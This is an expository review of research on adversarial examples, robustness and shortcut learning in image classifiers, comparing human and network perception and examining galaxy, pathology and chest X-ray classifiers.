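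People's agreement with the network also depends on which images are used. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the thing named. They then showed new participants either the best or the worst images and asked them to choose between the network's label and random alternatives. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If the network's representation of a penguin resembled ours, every image it confidently labels a penguin should look at least somewhat like one to us.

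The two teams' results conflict for static images. People matched all eight of Zhou and Firestone's static images to the right labels more often than chance. But those images contain a faint object, often near the centre, that is visible on close inspection. Participants also improved over the eight trials, perhaps through practice or by ruling out images they had already used. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images by a different method and showed people three at a time, next to photographs of the target object. Agreement was at chance, and no image did significantly better.

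They also tested 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time. If the networks had all found something that is really there, people might be expected to see it too. But when the choices included tempting alternatives, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, while people agreed with one another more often. Agreement between networks therefore did not indicate that people would agree with them.

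### What an image looks like and what it is

Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and a golden ring-shaped blob can look more like a bagel than like a baseball without anyone taking it for a real bagel. People distinguish between these two judgements, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express the difference because it can only give the label that fits best.

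On this view, some apparent errors, such as "bagel", come from judging the network's answer by what the image is, when the network can only rank labels by what the image looks like. Participants who had to rank labels in the same way often gave the same answer as the network.

This explains well why a network labels a meaningless pattern, but it explains the 99% confidence less well. An observer who was only ranking resemblances would presumably split her confidence when several labels fit about equally well, as people did with the volcano.

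The distinction is also less helpful for perturbed photographs, which show a real object. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggested that eyesight might be the reason, since a change too small for a screen to display cannot influence anyone, whatever their idea of a gibbon. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also make errors when an object's colour is changed or it is turned to an unusual angle, and people see those changes clearly but ignore them.

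### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested people on perturbations as small as those in ordinary adversarial examples, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps out of 255. They expected the object in the photograph to overwhelm the effect of such small changes, so they designed tasks in which recognising the object would not help. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing.

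The team ran three versions, with almost 400 people in each:

| The two copies | Question | What else could explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and less cat-like for the networks | Which looks more like a cat? | One copy may just be sharper |
| A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | One copy may look more distorted |
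| A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and another copy perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? Or, in other blocks, like a truck? | People may interpret an odd question differently |

The third version is the most convincing because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, which a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy could not explain. The question is strange, though, since people had to decide, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

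In this version, with a limit of 2/255, people chose the copy that the networks would choose on 52% of trials. With 389 participants, a result this far above 50% is very unlikely to be luck. A network that was not used to make the images chose the same copy on 85.3% of trials. If observers detect the perturbation on some trials and guess on the rest, these figures imply that people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on 71%. People were probably inattentive on some trials, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

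The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. Averaged over all four limits, people chose the intended copy about 55% to 57% of the time. When they classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255. The perturbation can therefore influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures without changing what people think either picture shows.

These perturbations were also more robust than most. The team calculated them against six networks and ensured they still worked when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, so that participants could sit at any distance from their screens. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network might not influence people at all.

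The team also compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. When 396 people chose between perturbations made with each, they more often picked the self-attention version as looking like the target. Those perturbations followed the outlines of objects more closely, so the result fits with people's reliance on shape. It also suggests that people and networks both respond to some faint but regular patterns in photographs.

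### Pictures built to divide robust networks

All of these studies used networks without defences against adversarial examples, so adversarial training might have brought the networks' judgements closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the 1,008 pictures they had built to make pairs of adversarially trained networks disagree.

The team used eight labels, four of animals, such as "lion", and four of vehicles, such as "race car". For each pair of networks and each pair of labels, they ran a search that adjusted 130 numbers controlling an image generator called BigGAN. Two of them set the mixture of the two labels, and the other 128 varied the rest of the picture. They ran the search eight times from different starting points, scored each picture by the lower of the two networks' confidences in their conflicting labels, and kept the best three.

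Sixty adults in the United States each judged 168 pictures without a time limit. For each picture, they chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

On pictures built to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance level. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not hopelessly ambiguous. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed. When participants were certain, the networks matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's majority answers matched at least 92.6% of the time.

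These figures partly reflect how the pictures were made. Because the two networks always gave opposite answers, each human choice had to match exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore had to be 50%, however human-like the group was. A single network could still have scored much higher, for example 86% if the other three averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants who judged pictures as one of the networks did, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment's main finding is that people did not consistently agree with any of the four networks.

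The same four networks matched people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on pictures made to get other networks to disagree. The team also tested 17 robust networks not used to make the pictures. On average, these matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. More robust networks matched people no more often than less robust ones.

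Even the gap of 14 percentage points is probably larger than the gap on everyday pictures, because the search kept only the most extreme disagreements between networks that it could find. On an ordinary photograph of a lion, two good networks choosing between "lion" and "race car" would almost always agree with each other and with people. The 17 additional networks resemble the four that the search targeted, so they probably share some of the same weaknesses. They agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the pictures, no more often than they agreed with people.

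Nobody can run the same search on a person, because it would mean showing someone thousands of slightly different pictures and adjusting each one according to the answers. People may have individual blind spots that such a search would reveal. Comparing people with networks that the search did not target only partly removes this unfairness, because the pictures were still chosen to make networks disagree, not people.

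### Evidence that adversarial training does help

Other experiments suggest that robust networks are closer to human vision than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) built images that ordinary and robust networks would classify differently. People's classifications tended to match the robust network's.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to design image perturbations that would affect people. They showed 119 participants a picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect". In the main comparisons, each perturbation had a length of at most 30, on a scale where two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

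When perturbations were limited to a length of 30, those designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people, but those designed with a robust network made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same length, had almost no effect, so the robust network's changes were unusually efficient at altering what people see. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

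But a length of 30 is much larger than the usual limits. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes every brightness value by about 20 steps out of 255, whereas a perturbation that stays within 4/255 can have a length of at most about 6. A perturbation this large can add parts of a new animal to the picture. If most people who see an altered dog then call it a crab, "crab" may be a reasonable answer, and the picture no longer fits the definition of an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating the judgment of people with unlimited time as the correct answer. Gaziv and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that people and robust networks respond to many of the same changes, but weaker evidence that people can be fooled. People also needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same effect, so the match was incomplete.

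In an adversarial example, a network reacts to a difference that people hardly notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite weakness in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are images that differ in ways the observer cannot detect. They made metamers for networks by adjusting random noise until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. They then asked about 20 people in each experiment to sort these images into 16 categories.

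Metamers from the early layers looked like the photographs. Those from the last layers of ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people sorted them at close to chance, although the networks gave them the same labels as the photographs. Training networks on repainted pictures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their last-layer metamers easier for people to recognize.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But even the best metamers were harder to recognise than real photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how robust a network was and how recognisable its metamers were. Something about adversarial training seems to help, but raising robust accuracy further may not. Reznik and colleagues reached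 a similar conclusion with their 17 networks.

When people failed to recognise a metamer, other networks usually failed too. Agreement also rose when Reznik and colleagues tested networks on pictures built to make other networks disagree. Both results suggest that much of the mismatch is specific to each network.

### Which errors people do not share

People in a hurry sometimes make the same errors as a classifier, and small perturbations bias people's choices in the same direction as a network's. But people who can take their time rarely misname a familiar object because of a perturbation of up to 16/255, while perturbations of that size or smaller routinely make ordinary networks give a wrong label. With fooling images, people can often see why a network might prefer one label to another, but they do not share its certainty, and for some images they see no resemblance. Adversarial training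 reduces the difference between people and networks but does not remove it.

This version applies to cats, trucks and other things almost everyone can recognise. None of these experiments tested specialists on faint galaxies or X-rays, where people disagree more about the right answer and may be easier to influence.

The effect of the answer list also matters to anyone who checks a classifier's labels by eye. An astronomer who has to decide whether a network's label fits a galaxy is in much the same position as Zhou and Firestone's participants, who preferred the network's label to a random one 74% of the time for patterns that showed nothing. Labeling the galaxy before seeing the network's answer, with "cannot tell" as an option, would be a stricter test.

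## Disturbing the images given to astronomical and medical classifiers

Adversarial examples come from a search for a classifier's weaknesses. Nothing in the sky or in a tissue sample runs such a search, so an astronomer could reasonably treat errors like the panda misclassified as a gibbon as a problem for banks and airports.

Most disturbances to images in a hospital, and nearly all of those in an observatory, would be accidents, but some people in medicine could profit from a wrong label. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, imagine someone altering scans so that an insurer's software approves a false claim, or a drug company altering follow-up scans so that tumours seem to have shrunk.

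Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy*, reply that accidents can have the same effect as an attack. File compression, a faulty detector or a cosmic ray (a fast particle that leaves a false bright mark on the detector) can each change a pixel. The researchers therefore use a search for a harmful pixel to represent all of these, and call it a "worst case scenario".

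A worst-case test searches for a change to an image that alters the classifier's label, and it is most informative when it finds none. If no change to any single pixel can alter a galaxy's label, a dead pixel can't alter it either. When the search succeeds, as with the panda, it does not show how often such a change would occur by accident.

### Searched pixels and stray pixels

Su and colleagues compared their one-pixel search with random changes, using the partly damaged CIFAR-10 images from Kaggle. For each image, they gave a random pixel a random colour and repeated this 100 times. The last column of the table is a calculation from their results, which assumes that every try on every image had the same chance of success:

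| Network | Search succeeded | At least one of 100 random pixels succeeded | Chance per random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 0.2% |

The true chance per pixel could be higher, because some images may be much easier to disturb than others. It could also be lower, because the networks already misclassified 12% to 15% of the images, and some of those may have counted as successes. The chance for a single stray pixel is still probably far below the 68% that people usually quote.

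The effect of a one-pixel change depends heavily on its position. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* reports that changes that had fooled a network almost never worked when applied to a random pixel instead, but often still worked on one of the eight pixels around the original. The weak spots are therefore small patches, and most were near the centre of the picture. If galaxy classifiers are similar, a fault would matter mainly when it fell on the galaxy itself.

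A stray pixel can also lower the network's confidence without changing the label, in one example from 99% to 52%. A catalogue that drops labels below a confidence threshold could then lose the object.

Real detector faults are often larger than a pixel, so changing one pixel is often a poor imitation of them. *Dataset of artefacts for machine learning applications in astronomy* (2025) includes whole columns of bad pixels, damaged pixels that lose part of the signal along a column, and white streaks where a bright star has overfilled the detector. In the Hubble Space Telescope's infrared camera, according to the *WFC3/IR Starter Guide* (2025), cosmic rays appear as long streaks or rounded blobs called "snowballs", and dead pixels form clusters near the edges. Larger faults may do more damage, since the search by Su and colleagues succeeded on 86.5% of images for the all-convolutional network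 when it could change three pixels.

However, astronomers remove most known faults before they analyse an image. *Hector Galaxy Survey* (2025) reports that between 0.024% and 0.169% of the pixels on each of the survey's four detectors were bad. The survey team excluded these pixels and the cosmic rays their software detected. Hubble's camera has about 50 slightly less sensitive spots, which cover 1.2% of the detector, and its data files flag them. Some faults still get through, because the software can miss a cosmic ray, for example, if the camera took too few readings during the exposure.

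A classifier therefore rarely receives a raw dead pixel. It receives what the cleaning missed or put in the pixel's place, and a one-pixel search doesn't imitate either very closely. The reply is more convincing for noise, which affects the whole image and is never completely removed by cleaning. Ford and colleagues' mathematics also supports a link between noise and adversarial examples, since a network that misclassifies some noisy copies of an image usually has an adversarial example close to that image.

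### Simulated galaxies with more noise

*DeepAdversaries*, the longer paper by Ćiprijanović and colleagues, tests both noise and single-pixel changes on simulated galaxies. The images imitate those of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which will photograph the same sky repeatedly for ten years. If the noise is random, a galaxy stands out about √10, or 3.2, times as clearly in ten years of combined exposures as in one year's.

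The team trained two networks to label ten-year images as spiral, elliptical or merging, then tested them on both ten-year and one-year images. The larger network, ResNet18, has about 11 million weights.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, ten-year images | Accuracy, one-year images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | With domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |
| Smaller network | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
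| Smaller network | With domain adaptation | 69% | 57% |

With ordinary training, ResNet18 classified most of the noisy galaxy images as mergers. Its accuracy was 43%, and labeling every image a merger would have been nearly as accurate, because about 36% of the images showed mergers. An astronomer who relied on these labels would conclude that galaxies collide far more often than they do.

These errors came from a shorter exposure, an ordinary difference between two sets of astronomical images, and nobody searched for them. This makes them much better evidence that classifiers can fail without an attacker than the one-pixel results are. However, the accuracies depend on how the team defined a correct label. The team used a formula based on how each galaxy's light is distributed, with sharp boundaries between the three types, so some errors may involve galaxies that an expert would also find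 ambiguous.

### How domain adaptation works

Domain adaptation trains a network to treat two kinds of images alike when only one kind has labels. Here, the network had labels for the ten-year images but not for the one-year images.

Just before the network calculates its three scores, it reduces each image to 256 numbers. With ordinary training, the numbers for noisy galaxies fell in a different region from those for clean galaxies, so the boundaries that the network had learned between the types no longer worked. Ćiprijanović and colleagues added a second penalty that grows as the two collections of numbers move apart:

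total penalty = labelling penalty + 0.05 × mismatch

mismatch = S(clean, clean) + S(noisy, noisy) − 2 · S(clean, noisy)

S is the average similarity between pairs of images. The similarity of two images is close to 1 when their 256 numbers are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are very different. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images, 0.7 among noisy ones, and 0.2 between clean and noisy ones. The mismatch is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. If training raises the similarity between clean and noisy images to 0.6, the mismatch falls to 0.1. To achieve this, the network has to rely on patterns that remain despite the noise. Calculating the mismatch doesn't require knowing what any of the galaxies are, so the noisy images need no labels.

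Domain adaptation raised ResNet18's accuracy on noisy images by 23 percentage points. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, by 10 points, which the team attributes to less overfitting, so some of the improvement on noisy images may have the same cause. The difference in accuracy between clean and noisy images fell from 29 points to 16 for ResNet18 and from 22 points to 12 for the smaller network.

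The experiment was an easy case for the method because both sets of images came from the same simulated galaxies, with the same proportion of each type. Two real surveys will usually contain different proportions. If the new survey has twice the proportion of mergers, making the two sets match could push some mergers into the regions for spirals and ellipticals. Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn that their version of the method ignores galaxy types and can cause problems when the new images include a type missing from the old ones.

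They also claim that domain adaptation protects against single-pixel changes, but the evidence is weaker. The one-pixel search changed ResNet18's label for 136 of 150 test images (91%), both with and without domain adaptation. The claim rests mainly on how far the 256 numbers moved when the label changed, an average distance of 16.8 with ordinary training and 38.1 with domain adaptation.

That distance is measured inside the network, and the change to the image was still only one pixel. Doubling all 256 numbers and halving the weights that come after them would also double every distance without changing any label. The search needed more rounds to find a harmful pixel, which is better evidence of some protection.

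### Slides of kidney and stomach cancer

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope, and hospitals increasingly scan these slides so that software can examine them too. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and two types of stomach cancer. They tested each network on slides from 249 patients at a different hospital. The networks scored 100 small tiles from each slide, and the average score determined the result.

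The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually shortened to "area under the curve". For two types of cancer, it equals the chance that a random patient with one type gets a higher score for that type than a random patient with the other. Suppose three patients with diffuse stomach cancer get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for that type, and two patients with the other type of stomach cancer get 0.6 and 0.2. The patient with diffuse cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is about 0.83. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

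The table shows the area under the curve when a search with repeated small steps altered the images. The limit ε applies to every brightness value:

| Network | Unaltered | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
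| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

An area of 0.000 means that the network ranked every pair of stomach patients the wrong way round. Random damage that made the slides unreadable would bring the area only to about 0.5, the same as guessing, so the deliberate search did much more harm than random damage would.

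To find out when people notice the changes, the team showed a doctor three tiles, each altered at 50 different strengths. The doctor began to notice the changes made for ResNet at a strength of about 0.19, 127 times the largest limit in the table. One observer and three tiles are too few for a reliable threshold, and 0.19 seems high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such studies, 0.19 would allow changes of 48 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On the same scale, the largest limit in the table, 0.0015, is less than half of one step, so people could not see those changes.

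This also limits what a hospital can learn from the result about accidental changes. As with the panda, saving the altered slide as an ordinary image file would remove most or all of the change. A scanner that produces such files could not introduce it, and an attacker would need to change the numbers after the software had opened the file.

The vision transformer, a self-attention network that compares small squares of the image, did much better than ResNet. Its area under the curve for kidney cancer was still 0.827 at the largest limit on the disturbance. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology software should use transformers because they offer "inherent protection".

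Adversarial training helped ResNet even more with kidney slides, and reduced its ordinary performance only a little. Results on X-rays can help show whether this training also prepares a network for accidental differences between images. Han and colleagues trained networks on about 191,000 chest X-rays, and their best adversarially trained network was about as accurate as an ordinary one. They then tested both networks on 22,433 X-rays from another collection, which differ in brightness. The adversarially trained network did about as well as the ordinary one overall, and slightly worse on some diagnoses, such as an enlarged heart. If learning to resist worst-case disturbances also protected a network against a change of hospital, the adversarially trained network should have done better than the ordinary one.

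### Whether transformers are safer

Pathology software now often relies on foundation models, large networks trained on up to millions of slides. A foundation model turns a patch of tissue into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier uses those numbers to assign a label. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models, all built on vision transformers.

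The researchers found that adding one fixed pattern to every image made the models fail. They designed the pattern for UNI2-h, whose accuracy in labelling tissue patches fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing among the nine tissue types would give. The same pattern reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the researchers had not used either model to design it. It also lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks.

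This does not directly contradict the 2022 results, because the 2026 study allowed much larger changes. Each value could change by up to 20, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 50 times the largest limit in the table above. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had also tried a slightly larger limit than the 2026 study's, 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. At that limit, a search with repeated steps changed the transformer's answer for 61% of kidney tiles and ResNet's for 64%, compared with 14% and 50% at a limit of 0.0015.

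The 2022 finding that the transformer was less sensitive than ResNet to changes of less than one brightness step still holds, but the broader claim that transformers have "inherent protection" does not. A hospital that chose a transformer for this reason would have little protection against larger changes, which can survive being saved in a file. It is less clear whether people would notice these changes. Wang and colleagues call the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but also report clear visual changes in one of their other image collections.

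The models' shared weakness may be related to how they recognise tissue. The pattern contains dark spots that resemble scattered cell nuclei, which pathologists and networks both use to identify tissue. Wang and colleagues suggest that these false nuclei draw the models' attention away from the real ones. The pattern had less effect on smooth muscle, which has a more uniform texture.

Combining many patches seems to reduce the damage. SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, answered 54.2% of questions correctly on unaltered slides and 49.1% when a similar pattern covered every patch. On one question, whether a tumour responds to oestrogen, accuracy fell further, from 79.3% to 60.6%. The researchers take this as proof that the errors do not average out. Some damage does remain, but the overall fall of 5 points is much smaller than the 85-point fall for UNI2-h on single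 patches.

One defence, a separate network trained to detect the pattern, caught 99.7% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. Another, added inside the models, barely helped UNI2-h and lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy from 49% to 10%.

Wang and colleagues also added random noise with the same limit of 20. It had almost no effect on any of the models and, as in the earlier experiments on digits, did far less harm than the pattern found by searching.

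### The same tissue on different scanners

The most direct way to study accidental disturbances is to scan the same slide on different machines. The tissue and the correct diagnosis stay the same, so any difference in the classifier's label must come from the equipment or the scanning.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports a test of this kind with three scanners and three models that grade prostate cancer. The researchers measured agreement between scanners with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, with larger differences in grade counting more heavily. The average score on the main grading scale was 0.956 for the best model, 0.929 for one based on Virchow2 and 0.905 for one based on UNI. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most differences were of a single grade.

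The fixed pattern reduced the accuracy of this same foundation model, Virchow2, to 25.5%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one task was grading prostate cancer and the other was naming tissue types. Still, it seems that a model can be fairly steady when a hospital changes its scanner and extremely fragile when someone searches for image changes that make it fail.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), however, reports that foundation models still give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the effect inside one such model, H-Optimus-0, as close to a simple shift, in which the numbers for all the patches from one scanner move in roughly the same direction. Even a small shift could therefore change the labels of many patches near a decision boundary in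 the same way.

A regular shift should also be easier to correct. Further training can teach a model to give similar numbers to the same tissue whatever the scanner, much as domain adaptation did for noisy galaxies. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* tested this by having a model pick the matching patch from another scanner among many similar-looking ones. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 means the true match always ranked first. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise concludes that matched scans are a practical resource for improving foundation models after their initial training.

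A scanner change could in principle also shift a model's confidence without changing the area under the curve, because the area depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner halved all five scores in the stomach cancer example, the area would still be 0.83, but none of the three diffuse patients would reach a threshold of 0.5, which two of them reached before. A hospital that checked only the area under the curve would not notice the drop in scores.

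Astronomers do not seem to have published a similar test of galaxy classifiers on real detector faults in 2025 or 2026. Observatories already keep the maps of bad pixels and collections of known artefacts needed for one. Astronomers could copy recorded faults into images of galaxies with known labels, clean the images in the usual way, count how many of the classifier's labels change, and check whether the changes cluster in one part of the detector or the sky. Running a one-pixel search on the same galaxies would show how much the worst case overstates the ordinary risk.

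## Audits that found scientific classifiers using the wrong cue

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right label in the collected images but is not what the classifier is supposed to recognise. For example, if most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital, the look of that hospital's X-rays predicts disease. A network that relies on this cue will still do well on held-out images from the same collection, because the cue predicts disease there too.

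Several teams have audited apparently successful classifiers to find out what the models had learned, without searching for perturbations. Most of the problems they found came from how people had collected the images.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both systems combined and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

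Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH, the two hospital systems used for training. A program could therefore do well without looking at the lungs, by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. The program's area under the curve would be the average of these two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they tried this, a check they added only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

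Recognising the hospital cannot help to rank patients within one hospital. The network's area under the curve was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as for networks trained on either hospital system's X-rays alone. Combining the collections had raised the overall score to 0.931 without improving the diagnosis at either place. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so the overall score was misleading and performance had not collapsed in Indiana. The Indiana result is uncertain, however, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

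To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated score, the team built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every collection, and only the division of cases between the systems changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Area under the curve, same two systems | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
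| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from its training hospitals the more strongly the hospital predicted disease. On images from Indiana, it did worse with every unequal division of cases between the training hospitals than with the equal one, although the margins of error there are wide.

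A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

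Using X-rays from a single hospital would not have solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. A hospital that tested such a network on its own X-rays could have used it for years without noticing a problem, perhaps until it replaced a machine.

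### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. The positive and negative images came from separate sources, so a network could get a perfect score by recognising the source.

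Networks trained on this collection did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The loss remained when the team counted only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They made this check because journals tend to print clear cases, so "positive" might have meant different things in the two collections.

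They then swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate of COVID-19 moved towards the collection that the new marker resembled, and it moved further than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the picture also raised the estimate, because patients in the two collections had stood or lain differently.

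The networks could also learn real signs of the disease. An image generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones changed markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. DeGrave and colleagues still concluded that real signs accounted for only a minority of the performance. Half of the performance disappeared when the networks were tested in Spain, and some of the rest could have come from cues present in both places, such as the patient's sex or position. The second part of this argument is weaker, because the team showed that networks can recognise these cues in both places but did not measure how much the classifiers gained from them.

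The audit appeared in October 2020, within months of the classifiers it examined. It could be done that quickly because a second public collection of COVID-19 X-rays already existed. The same test would have been impossible for a rare disease with only one collection.

Other choices of data offered even easier shortcuts. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of the published papers took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five, so a network could have done well by separating children from adults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked the collections instead of the classifiers, using networks that each detected a single property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut.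 Sharpness and contrast each separated the X-rays in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists, but not those in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### Tissue slides and camera traps

Microscope slides also carry traces of the hospital that prepared them. In *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for finding shortcuts, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that pathology models can rely on a slide's origin. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied this using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals. Networks trained on this collection had seemed able to predict survival and gene mutations from the tissue's appearance.

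Howard and colleagues examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Survival and mutations differed between the contributing hospitals, and networks could easily identify which hospital a slide came from, even after the usual colour corrections. Tests on held-out slides from the same hospitals therefore made the predictions look better than they were. Howard and colleagues proposed putting all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set. Without that rule, adding more slides from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

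Camera traps can also let a classifier use the wrong cue, because each camera stays in one place and photographs nearly the same background every time. If one camera mostly records coyotes, its background predicts "coyote". In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested networks on pictures from twenty camera traps. The networks did very well on new pictures from the cameras used in training and poorly on pictures from other cameras. An ecologist who tests a classifier on random pictures held back from every camera will therefore overestimate how well it works at a new site. The result does not prove that the networks relied on the background, since a new camera may also have different light or a different angle.

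### Hiding the lungs

Testing a network on images from a new site can show that something is wrong, but not which cue the network was using. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the region a doctor would examine and checked whether networks could still give the right answer. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They trained some networks on full images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on images that showed only the lungs. Because an outline of the lungs still reveals their shape, the team repeated the test with plain rectangles.

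When a rectangle covered the lungs in both the training and test images, the network's area under the curve was still 0.74 for pneumonia and higher for the other conditions. A formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the network was evidently using other information. A radiology resident with five years of experience examined a sample of the masked images that included 35 instances of the conditions. He identified two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

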